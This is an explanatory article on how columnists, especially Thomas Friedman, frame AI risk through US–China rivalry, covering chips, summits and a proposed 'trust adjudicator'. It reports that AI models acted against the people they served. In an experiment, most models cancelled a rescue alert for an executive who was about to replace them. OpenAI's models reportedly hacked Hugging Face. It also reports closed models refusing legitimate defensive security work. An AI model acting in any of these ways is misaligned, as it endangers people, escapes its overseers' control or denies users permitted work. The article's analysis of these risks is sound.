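# How Foreign-Affairs Columnists Framed AI Risk Through United States–China Relations

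## What the columnists were arguing about

OpenAI, an American company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months newspapers were publishing opinion pieces about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Columnists who write about foreign affairs and national security mostly asked whether the United States and China could trust each other enough to set limits on AI, and what would happen if one of them got far ahead. A technology writer might instead ask what the machines could do and whether their makers could control them. Thomas Friedman of The New York Times became the leading advocate of common rules. Other writers thought a Chinese lead was the gravest danger, and Chinese and Hong Kong writers answered both camps.

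### Columns, guest essays and editorials

Foreign-affairs columnists write regular, signed opinion pieces about relations between states, drawing on travel and interviews with officials and executives. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sends a column to subscribers every Friday. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, published in October 2025, Froman asked whether it would matter if one country reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most tasks, six months before the other. Within a few paragraphs, Froman discusses an American government test of a Chinese model, factory robots, and Beijing's new limits on rare-earth exports, and treats them all as part of one contest. This approach is typical of the genre, so readers of these columns learn about AI mainly through what two states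 might do with it.

A guest essay is a one-off piece by someone outside the newspaper, often a professor, a former official or the head of a company. Newspapers long called these op-eds; The New York Times dropped that word in 2021. An editorial is unsigned and gives the newspaper's own view.

The labels matter because they show whose opinion the reader is getting. When Friedman argues for talks with Beijing, he is not stating The New York Times's position, and its editorial board may disagree. Columnists also publish regularly, so readers can see how their views change over three years. A guest essayist usually has no such record in the paper and may well have a stake in the subject, as when a chip executive writes about chip exports or the head of an AI company writes about AI rules. China's state and party press is much closer to the government, so an unsigned commentary there is better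 read as a signal from officials than as a newsroom's independent judgement.

### Four dangers under one name

Writers on all sides use "AI risk" for at least four different things, sometimes within a single piece.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. No known AI system has been impossible to stop, but a partial case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described the attack to the United Nations Security Council that September. He said the staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. People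 who fear loss of control have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, and they believe nobody could fight back against it as Hugging Face did against OpenAI's models.

Misuse by small actors means that criminals, terrorists or small states use AI to do damage that once took a large state. In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how near this is by testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it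 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so the result suggests that the likely victims are small, badly protected businesses rather than banks. But Moonshot had already announced that it would publish the model for anyone to run.

Military escalation is the risk that AI speeds up or distorts decisions in a crisis until two armed states end up in a war that neither chose. For example, a warning system might mistake a naval exercise for an attack and recommend a response within minutes, leaving the officer in charge no time to check it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, a sign that both governments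 take the risk seriously.

Dominance by a rival state means that one country gets far enough ahead in AI to dictate to the rest. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a June 2026 interview, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls an example from that April. The White House realized that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could carry out cyberattacks serious enough to destabilize the internet and the financial system. The administration intervened, and for some time almost nobody could use the model. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, Beijing would have decided who could use it. The fear extends beyond one model because some people in the industry expect an AI that can write its own successor to give its owner a permanent lead. Mallaby calls that belief a delusion, arguing that armies and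 companies take a long time to put any new system to use, however capable it is.

Confusing these dangers is a problem because a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. A large American lead addresses Chinese dominance but does nothing about a criminal with a downloaded model. Mallaby says that Trump administration officials he has met can talk at length about staying ahead of China but have "zero to say" about dangerous models spreading to everyone else. He even suggests that a somewhat stronger China might reduce the risk of war between the superpowers.

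### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies make the strongest models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. America has a handful of companies building competitive models, while China has dozens, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and even the food-delivery firm Meituan.

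Estimates of how far Chinese companies trail American ones depend on who is measuring, and when. The usual method is to take the best Chinese model and ask how long ago an American model was equally good. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

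Headlines varied much more than these estimates did. The day after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the gap closed, based on coding tests and a ranking of text models. The British and American testers then found that the same model was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. One model can trail another by a small percentage on a test and also by half a year, so a writer can choose the figure that makes China look close or far behind.

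By December the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave the top ten places to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the difference had been 4 points. Some of the increase may come from a change to the index, which gave more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that models carry out alone, where Chinese models are weaker. But the rise from 12 points to 18 followed several American releases that lifted the top American score by seven points in little more than a month, while the top Chinese score rose by one. Chinese companies had also had an advantage on price, but the article describes a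 reversal there too: GLM-5.4, from the Beijing company Z.ai, cost about five times as much per task as a higher-scoring OpenAI model.

The two industries also differ in how openly they release their models. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, are public, so anyone can run and alter it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge little, which attracts users, and that more users lead to improvements that attract still more. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it appeared. American frontier labs mostly keep their models closed and sell access. There are exceptions in both countries, since OpenAI published an open-weight model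 in August 2025 and Alibaba kept its large Qwen3-Max closed a month later. Openness matters to the argument about risk because a company can cut off a customer who abuses a closed model, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Washington's main tool in the contest is export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration imposed the central ones in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The controls left gaps, such as allowing Chinese companies to rent American chips in data centres in other countries, which the Trump administration moved to stop in November 2026. Under the new rule, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their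 end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need extra licences.

The controls have constrained Chinese AI labs without stopping their progress. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a White House figure that gives the United States 74 percent of the world's computing power, and quotes an analyst who says the shortage pushed Chinese labs to find more efficient ways of doing the same calculations. American security agencies offered another explanation in September 2026, when they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training their own models on the answers. China's foreign ministry called the charge "groundless". If the agencies are right, China is close to the frontier partly because its companies copy American models, and American companies could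 make that copying harder. Whether China is trying to reach AGI first is a separate dispute.

### Three positions

People who make the race-to-win argument believe that the main AI danger is an authoritarian China in the lead. They conclude that the United States must stay ahead, and they judge export controls, safety rules and diplomacy by how each affects the American lead.

Columnists who argue for building trust, especially Friedman, believe that AI threatens both countries no matter which one leads, so Washington and Beijing must agree on common rules even as they compete.

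Writers who make the narrow-deal argument doubt that the United States and China will come to trust each other in time, or at all. They think the two rivals can still agree on a few limited measures that serve both, such as an incident channel, which is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack.

Many people hold views from more than one side of the argument. Mallaby is happy for America to be the stronger power, but he worries more about dangerous models spreading than about America's lead, and he raises the possibility of trading some chip controls for a joint agreement with China. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes at the front of the race, but he told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

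### Chronology

Readers can tell from a column's date which contest its author had in view. According to the German broadcaster DW, China has gone from as much as five years behind the United States to only a few months behind, so a writer who assumed a comfortable American lead in 2023 was working from a common estimate of the time. Diplomacy also moved quickly, with Trump and Xi meeting three times in 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers the second meeting, in Washington. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the third, which was warm but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

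- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model.
- 1 November 2023: The United States and China both sign a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park, England.
- 15 November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva.
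- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, in Lima, back human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek publishes its open-weight model R1, and American technology shares soon fall by about $1 trillion.
- 23 July 2025: Trump speaks at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race".
- 9 October 2025: China tightens its export controls on rare earths.
- April 2026: The White House restricts access to Anthropic's Mythos.
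- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- 8 September 2026: American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models.
- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- 16 November 2026: The United States restricts China's remote use of American chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

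## Thomas Friedman's case for US–China trust on AI

Thomas Friedman joined The New York Times in 1981, writes its foreign-affairs column and has won three Pulitzer Prizes. His best-known book, *The World Is Flat* (2005), explains how trade and the internet let people in distant countries compete and work together, and his columns on AI start from the same interest. Between 2023 and 2026 he called first for a broad coalition to govern AI, then for a moral referee inside every AI system that America and China build, and later for joint action against AI-assisted cyberattacks. By 2026, supporters of narrow deals could also accept his main request.

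### A demonstration and an endorsement

Friedman first wrote about the subject at length in "Our New Promethean Moment", a column of 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, had demonstrated the model to him. Mundie was preparing to brief his fellow board members at Planet Word, a language museum that Friedman's wife founded, on how chatbots would affect words and writing. Friedman came away convinced that AI would force societies to change almost everything at once. He thought no government or company could manage that alone, so he called for "complex adaptive coalitions" of businesses, governments, educators, moral philosophers and competing superpowers. China was one of many participants in these coalitions, and he had no particular plan for it.

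The following year, in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I*, Friedman (2024) endorsed Kamala Harris a week before the presidential election, partly because he expected AGI to arrive during the next president's term. Mundie had told him that "polymathic" AGI, a system that outdoes every human in every field at once, from physics to Shakespeare, was conceivable within three to five years. Friedman wanted a president who could assemble a global coalition to govern such systems. He thought Trump, who had taken more than 18 months of his first term to appoint a science adviser, was unsuited to the job.

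The endorsement also introduced the idea the later columns depend on. Mundie had just written a book, *Genesis*, with former Google head Eric Schmidt and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. *Genesis* describes two "alignment problems". The technical problem is to make an AGI act on human values and intentions, and the diplomatic problem is to get humans to cooperate on doing so. Mundie told Friedman that people could not supervise machines that would outsmart them, so engineers would have to build moral values into the machines themselves. If so, the countries that make the machines need some agreement on which values to build in, which requires diplomacy as well as engineering.

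In October 2024, though, Friedman still saw China as a competitor rather than the partner in that agreement. China or the European Union might write the rules for AI, he thought, if Congress was too slow to write America's. His example of a country with the wrong values was Russia.

His emphasis changed after he visited China that winter. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, Friedman (2024) compared the two countries to two elephants looking at each other through a straw. He wrote that they had far more to discuss than trade and Taiwan, because the world faced runaway AI, climate change and disorder spreading from collapsing states. He even praised Trump for inviting Xi to the inauguration, an idea that had drawn quiet laughter in Washington.

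### Beijing and Shanghai, 2025

In March 2025 Friedman was in Beijing for the China Development Forum, an annual meeting between Chinese officials and foreign executives and scholars. He told a group of Chinese economists there about a nightmare he claimed to have had, in which it was 2030 and America could sell China only soybeans, while China could sell America only soy sauce. The joke depends on his guess that once every product contains AI, neither country will dare to buy anything complicated from the other.

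A few days later, Friedman visited Shanghai and came home alarmed. In *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America*, Friedman (2025) contrasted the Tomorrowland at Shanghai Disneyland with what he called the real one, a new research centre roughly the size of 225 football fields that belongs to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Klein (2025), introducing a Times podcast interview with Friedman, reported that he thought the Washington consensus on China as a hostile adversary was dangerous and out of date. Friedman believed that China's manufacturing and technology had advanced enough to surpass America's in many ways.

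Trade plays a large part in Friedman's case because of his Shanghai trip. He had been looking at goods that Americans would want to buy, and he wondered what would make them safe to buy. People who fear a Chinese lead usually think of weapons or surveillance.

### The argument of September 2025

Friedman set out his whole case in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* in September 2025. He begins by predicting that intelligence, which people used to have and tools lacked, will spread like steam into products such as watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, all of them connected and collecting data. He thought this change was close, and compared the world to water at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree below boiling.

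Friedman's main example is an artificial hip. He imagines that the best hip replacement in the world comes from China and contains Chinese AI, which studies how the patient moves and adjusts the joint as she walks. He says he would refuse it unless the United States and China had agreed on a common ethical design for such devices. TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, had already raised the same worry. In 2020 Trump ordered a sale of its American business because the app gathered its users' locations and their browsing and search histories, which Beijing might obtain and use to influence them. Friedman argues that once AI is in everything, jet engines and power grids will raise the same problem as TikTok.

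Governments had begun to behave as Friedman predicts. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Chinese software from new internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, because of the data such cars could collect. But in the TikTok dispute, ByteDance agreed in December 2025 to move the American service into a joint venture, in which it owns less than a fifth and the American software company Oracle guards the users' data. Apple has stored its Chinese customers' cloud data in China, with a local partner, since 2018. Local storage and local control kept both products on sale without any agreement on ethics, so trade in intelligent goods may need much less shared morality than Friedman supposes.

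A dual-use technology can do good or harm depending on who holds it, as a hammer can build a neighbour's house or smash it. Friedman calls AI the first "quadruple-use" technology because the machine can also make the choice. A person may tell a robot to mow the lawn or to tear up the neighbour's, and one day the robot may decide by itself to do either, which makes four uses in all.

To show that his concern was not fanciful, Friedman quoted a Bloomberg article about an experiment by researchers working with Anthropic. They told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. The models then learned that the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. They could cancel the rescue alert but had been instructed to cancel only false alarms. More than half of them cancelled it anyway. The researchers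 had invented the emergency and designed it to leave the models few alternatives, so the experiment shows that models can choose such an action but provides little evidence of how often they would.

Governments built and held nuclear weapons, so two governments could negotiate limits on them. AI companies, by contrast, are private and answer to shareholders and customers, and some publish their models for anyone to use. A model that could give an illiterate farmer in India expert planting advice, spoken in his own dialect, could also help someone else work out how to poison every seed in the region. Friedman expects criminals and terrorists with these tools to destabilize both countries long before the two fight each other.

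Friedman therefore concludes that the United States and China must compete and cooperate at once, with equal energy, an approach he calls by the business term "co-opetition". He does not ask anyone to slow down. He accepts that whoever reaches superintelligence first will gain enormous economic and military advantages, and that neither government will therefore accept constraints that hold back its own industry. This explains his unusual remedy, a safety component inside each model. Unlike a treaty capping the size of models, such a component might not slow the race.

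The concession also means that Friedman's remedy has to reassure an American patient about a Chinese hip implant, stop criminals from misusing a chatbot, and keep a superintelligence on humanity's side. Rules about where a company stores its data would help reassure the patient but would not stop a machine from defying its makers. Friedman needs one mechanism that works for all three problems, and he takes it from Mundie.

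### How the trust adjudicator would work

Mundie starts from the principle that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow. Friedman writes that asking them to govern a fleet of autonomous drones would be like asking a dog to regulate the New York Stock Exchange. So Mundie would install a "trust adjudicator", a kind of internal referee, in every AI system built by the United States, China and any other participating countries.

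1. A person gives the system an instruction, or the system forms a plan of its own.
2. Before anything happens, the adjudicator compares the proposed action with written law, such as the bans on theft, fraud, murder and identity theft that every large economy has. Neither country has to adopt the other's laws.
3. If no written law covers the action, the adjudicator turns to doxa, an ancient Greek word for the beliefs that people in a community share. Friedman's examples are honesty, fairness, respect for human life and treating others as one would wish to be treated.
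4. The adjudicator lets the action go ahead or blocks it.

The check applies equally to people's instructions and the machine's own plans, so Mundie hopes it will cover all four of Friedman's uses.

Part of Mundie's adjudicator already exists. AI companies use separate models to screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers, and to block, for instance, help with biological weapons. But each company writes a fairly short list of forbidden subjects for its own product. Mundie's adjudicator would have to assess any action, under rules agreed by two rival governments, in products as different as a chatbot and a pacemaker, and in a pacemaker it would have only a fraction of a second to do so.

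Friedman offers one experiment as evidence that a machine can learn doxa. About six months before the column, Mundie and several colleagues tried to teach rudimentary moral reasoning to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by training it on 200 fables from two countries. Fables are supposed to suit this purpose because they convey a moral rule through a short story, as with George Washington and the cherry tree. Mundie called the experiment small and said it showed promise. Friedman does not say which two countries the fables came from, how the team tested the model, or whether it did better than a model that had not been trained on them. An ordinary chatbot's training text already includes most famous fables, so without that comparison nobody can tell what the 200 added.

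Even a model that learned the fables perfectly would have trouble applying them. People in both countries tell children not to lie. Yet doctors in China have often told a patient's family about a cancer before, or instead of, telling the patient, and many families regard that as kindness. If a patient asks an AI medical assistant directly whether she is dying, the assistant needs a way to decide which custom to follow. Friedman defines doxa as beliefs that a community shares and then treats them as universal, but in cases like this one, two countries share a rule and can apply it differently.

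The reasoning is also circular. Mundie says humans cannot supervise the machines because the machines will outsmart them. But the adjudicator is a machine too, and one clever enough to judge a superintelligence would be just as hard to supervise. Friedman says elsewhere in the column that nobody fully understands how today's systems work. He also admits that the project may be impossible, because the machines may already be able to evade ethical controls, and says he would love to hear a better idea.

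Mundie would have Washington and Beijing set up three working groups to build the adjudicator, following the model of American and Soviet arms negotiations. The first would work out how to apply the trust test across different models and platforms. The second would draft laws and regulations for countries to adopt. Diplomats in the third would recruit other governments and plan protection against those that refused. The two powers would then announce a zone of trusted AI and tell everyone else to comply if they wanted to trade with or connect to it.

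All the engineering is therefore left to a working group that does not yet exist. The device is meant to create trust between the two governments, but they would need a good deal of trust to build it, since each would have to believe that the other's engineers had not hidden a back door in it.

### A request that is legal in one country only

A request to empty a stranger's bank account is an easy case. Both countries forbid theft, so the adjudicator blocks the request wherever the user is.

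Suppose a student in Chicago asks an AI assistant to write a leaflet calling for an end to one-party rule in China and email it to 50 people in Shanghai. The First Amendment protects the leaflet in the United States, but Article 105 of China's criminal law makes it a crime to incite others to subvert state power, and Chinese courts have imprisoned people for similar essays. Mundie intends the adjudicator to consult written law, but the two countries' laws conflict in this case.

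Friedman gives one hint about how to choose when he says that any AI should follow the rules of its host country, wherever its maker is based. This gives a clear answer when only one country is involved, so the assistant would write the leaflet for a user in Chicago and refuse a user in Shanghai. An American assistant in Shanghai would then enforce Chinese censorship through a component that Washington had helped to design, which Friedman does not discuss. But the email has two host countries, so the working groups would need another rule, and each obvious candidate would offend one of the governments.

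| Rule when the two laws conflict | What the assistant does | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the law where the user is | Sends the leaflet | Beijing, because a foreign AI has broken Chinese law inside China |
| Obey both countries' laws | Blocks the leaflet | Washington, because Chinese law now limits what people may say in Chicago |
| Enforce only the bans that both countries share | Sends the leaflet, even for a user in Shanghai | Beijing, because its own law no longer applies to AI at home |

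Doxa cannot resolve the conflict between the two written laws, because the adjudicator uses it only where no written law exists. Even if doxa did apply, honesty and respect for life would not settle whether a government may forbid calls for its own replacement.

Excluding political speech from the scheme would not remove the conflict, which also affects Friedman's artificial hip. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. If Chinese officials asked the manufacturer to track an American diplomat through the implant, Chinese law would require the company to comply and American law would forbid it. The adjudicator is meant to solve this problem, which TikTok also raises, but it would help only if a Chinese company had built it to refuse an order from the Chinese government.

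The adjudicator can fail even where American and Chinese laws agree. Both countries ban breaking into other people's computers, but security staff do many of the same things to test their own defences. Hugging Face's staff probably ran into this problem in 2026, when closed American models refused to help them fend off an attack. An adjudicator that judges only the request, without information about who is asking or why, will keep refusing legitimate security work.

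Finally, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, including by removing the adjudicator. Friedman would penalize defectors by shutting them out of trade with the trusted zone. That would matter to a car maker or a government, but a gang that had removed the adjudicator from a free model would have no such trade to lose. Friedman's next big column on the subject is about people like these.

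### May 2026: from a new species to two men in a cave

A week before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Friedman asked them to make the meeting as important as Richard Nixon's with Mao Zedong in 1972. The column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026), followed announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI that they would limit who could use their newest models because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

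In September 2025, Friedman's central concern was what Mundie called a new species, a superintelligent machine with its own purposes. In May he still used the word "species", but he focused on people who would use AI to do harm. He pictured two men in a cave using a laptop, a satellite internet terminal and the latest AI to attack the power or water supply of any society they chose. He warned that terrorists, criminals, political groups and small states could do the same with little money and almost no expertise.

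Mundie explained why this should worry two governments that already hack each other. For years the United States and China had planted malicious software in each other's networks, but neither blacked out the other's capital because each knew the other would respond in kind. Mundie likened this to nuclear deterrence. The threat of retaliation does not restrain a gang in a cave, which has no electricity grid to lose.

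In the May column, Friedman described a narrower danger and proposed a narrower remedy, leaving out the trust adjudicator, the fables and the trusted zone. Mundie asked the two governments to come together, "if only on this narrow issue", by controlling who gets the new models and building defences in case the models leak. Friedman argued that governments could not do this alone and wanted the "G2" (the United States and China) to work with an "I7" of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. He also called Trump very wise for considering government oversight of models before their release, 18 months after calling him unfit to govern AI at all.

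Friedman does not say why he now asked for less. The most likely reason is that the danger already existed, in products their own makers were holding back, and two leaders could act on it at a summit a few days away. A request to control some hacking tools fits on a summit agenda much better than a universal moral code. His language stayed as sweeping as before, and the column ends by saying that humanity must govern itself on a planetary scale or go under together.

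The Nixon–Mao precedent fits a narrow agreement on cyberattacks fairly well, but it gives little support to the shared ethical code Friedman had proposed eight months earlier. By 1972 Nixon and Mao had been enemies for two decades, and their governments disagreed about Taiwan, Vietnam and communism. They cooperated because both feared the Soviet Union, whose troops had fought China's on their shared border three years before. Kissinger, who prepared Nixon's visit to China in secret, later wrote *Genesis* with Mundie. It is encouraging for Friedman's case that the two sides needed neither shared values nor much trust. In the communiqué they issued in Shanghai, each stated its own view on the subjects where they differed.

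The comparison with Nixon and Mao is weaker in treating AI as a common enemy like the Soviet Union. American and Chinese companies make and sell the AI systems that Friedman fears, and both countries expect to grow richer and stronger by improving them. To control AI, each government has to restrain some of its own leading firms rather than oppose an outside power, as Nixon and Mao did.

Robert Wright, an American journalist, shares Friedman's view. After Anthropic's Mythos appeared, he argued in his NonZero Newsletter that the United States and China are not in a zero-sum game when both can lose together, as in a pandemic, and that self-interest should in theory push them to cooperate. He noticed that this point came mostly from "old timers" such as Friedman, The Economist and himself, and that younger foreign-policy specialists seemed uninterested.

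Two countries that face a shared loss can both gain from an agreement, but they may not keep it. If each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, both will press ahead and end up worse off. Defence against criminals is an easier case than most, because a country that repairs its own software benefits even if the other does nothing. Warning the other side about a flaw also has little downside, unless the country's own spies are using that flaw.

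Events after May supported the timing of Friedman's prediction that Chinese models would soon have the same hacking abilities as American ones. Ten weeks after he made it, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which completely took over an undefended test network once. That falls well short of two men in a cave switching off a country's electricity, but it shows that a model with some of these hacking abilities could reach the public within months.

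Friedman's seven companies do not include Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, and the leading Chinese firm changes every few months. An agreement limited to those seven could be out of date before the next summit, and a single firm outside it could publish the kind of model weights that the seven had agreed to withhold.

Newspapers abroad reprint Friedman's columns, sometimes in shortened form. A version in the Oman Observer, *US, China have a common foe* (The New York Times), ended with the warning that time had run out on AI's cyberattacking powers. It included the danger and the call for the two countries to act together, but not Mundie's account of deterrence or the seven companies.

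### Before the summits of September and November 2026

Friedman published again just before the next two meetings between Trump and Xi. La Nación, an Argentine newspaper, carried a Spanish translation on 23 September, the day before the Washington summit. *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026) opens with Trump's February 2020 forecast that the coronavirus would, in theory, "miraculously" disappear by April as the weather warmed. According to the newspaper's summary, Friedman urges Trump and Xi to contain the risks of AI before a crisis forces them to act too late.

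The pandemic is a better comparison than 1972 in one respect, because a virus threatens every country and a government that ignores it early suffers more later. But Covid-19 also counts against Friedman's hopes, since Washington and Beijing spent much of 2020 blaming each other for it. The headline, which translates as "Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry between the US and China", goes further than he had gone before. A year earlier he had wanted the two countries to compete and cooperate with equal energy, but the headline puts cooperation first. Newspapers usually write the headlines, so the wording may not be his.

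Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel on AI safety. The agreement was much less than Friedman had asked for in 2025 but fairly close in spirit to his request in May.

Friedman's next column appeared in Uruguay's El País on 18 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit. *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (Friedman, 2026) forecast a great change in relations between the two countries. According to the newspaper's summary, 2027 will be the year in which both fully understand the scale of AI, as an astonishing opportunity and an unprecedented threat. Friedman had opened the September 2025 column by saying that China and America did not yet know AI would drive them closer together. More than a year and two summits later, he still placed that realization in the future.

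### One adviser

Mundie gave Friedman the demonstration in 2023 and "tutorials" in 2024. In 2025 Friedman described Mundie as a friend and "AI adviser" and said he had relied heavily on Mundie's thinking. In 2026 he called Mundie his "tutor and partner". The adjudicator, the three working groups, the deterrence argument and the phrase about a narrow issue came from Mundie.

Friedman is open about relying on Mundie, and because he is not an engineer, he has to learn about AI from others. Mundie knows the industry and takes part in a dialogue on AI between American and Chinese experts. Friedman told readers in 2024 that Mundie still advised Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and sat on the board of the museum. The columns of September 2025 and May 2026 mention neither connection and describe Mundie as a former Microsoft executive. The proposals don't obviously favour Microsoft, but readers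 who had missed the 2024 column had less information to judge them by.

The columns' greater weakness is their narrow sourcing. Neither the September 2025 column nor the May 2026 column quotes anyone in China, though both are about what China should agree to. Friedman bases his claim that Chinese officials understand the danger on Mundie's impression that the Chinese he meets worry more about AI than many people in American government and industry do. Mundie is also the only engineer Friedman quotes on whether anyone could build the adjudicator.

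Cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell said that Friedman's claims about advanced AI lack evidence, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Friedman's examples included models that taught themselves to translate and chatbots that pursue hidden agendas. Mitchell said that training data could explain both and that others had already debunked them.

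Friedman and Mitchell disagree less about translation than they seem to. Friedman wrote that nobody programmed the models to translate and that they absorbed languages through exposure, like a child in a multilingual home. Mitchell also attributes the ability to exposure to text in several languages. They differ on whether it amounts to a leap towards a new species, but translation is weak evidence for Friedman's view, since a system can learn to translate from examples without having any purposes.

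Hidden agendas are a harder question. A model that cancels a rescue alert may be imitating the many stories in its training data about machines that resist being switched off. That would be a good reason to doubt that it has goals as a person does, but the executive in the server room would still die. And since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, concern about what AI systems do on their own no longer depends on staged experiments. Mitchell's criticism weakens Friedman's description of AI as a species more than his demand for controls.

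### Does Friedman overrate China?

Other critics, on both the left and the right, think Friedman comes home from China too impressed. A writer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, mocked an earlier Friedman column about how Elon Musk and Taylor Swift could mend relations between the two countries. The complaint was about his reporting, specifically what he had failed to learn in Beijing, and not about AI.

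The Washington Examiner published a conservative objection six days after Friedman's September 2026 column, in an article tagged with Friedman's name, among others. In *China is not our peer*, David Harsanyi (2026) dismissed the idea that China is America's equal as wishful or misguided, at least as long as the United States keeps a free and open economy. If he is right, the term "G2" overstates China's standing, and Washington does not need to write the rules jointly with Beijing.

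Harsanyi has the stronger case on frontier models. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, says in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) that American labs have an undisputed lead of six to nine months and about seven times as much computing capacity. Earlier in 2026, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at only two to three months, but December's rankings show the American models pulling ahead again. In 2025 Friedman mostly praised Chinese factories and engineering, for which he has more evidence. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and more electric cars than any other country.

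Neither Friedman's trade argument nor his argument about small attackers requires China to be a peer of the United States in AI. The trade argument depends on Chinese products that Americans want to buy, and a Chinese artificial hip can be the best in the world even if Chinese chatbots are not. The argument about small attackers depends on Chinese models that are easy to download and good enough to do damage. Kimi K3 was both, though it trailed the leading American models. A country some months behind can still make American restraint useless by giving similar tools away.

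Harsanyi's point is a stronger objection to the trusted zone, where Washington and Beijing would set terms for everyone else. A country with a clear lead could set up such a zone with its allies, write the rules to suit democracies, and leave China to decide whether to comply. Friedman would presumably answer that a zone without China leaves out half of the world's AI powers and many of the free models, but he has not said why Washington should not try an allied zone first.

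## Comparing AI with nuclear arms control

Mundie modelled his three working groups on the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, and other writers on AI have drawn on the same talks. The two countries limited their most dangerous weapons while deeply distrusting each other, and Friedman wants something similar from the United States and China. But those limits depended on physical facts about missiles and bombs, only some of which also hold for AI.

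### From Kissinger to the columnists

The comparison appeared in The Washington Post shortly before ChatGPT was released. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, the foreign-affairs columnist David Ignatius reported on a talk that Kissinger, then 99, gave by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022. Kissinger warned that without limits on AI the leading powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe". He wanted Biden to tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage, and that they should therefore agree not to fight a high-tech war. Each country would then set up a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart. Ignatius cautioned that, according to American officials, China would not discuss limits on its nuclear weapons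 until it had caught up with the United States and Russia.

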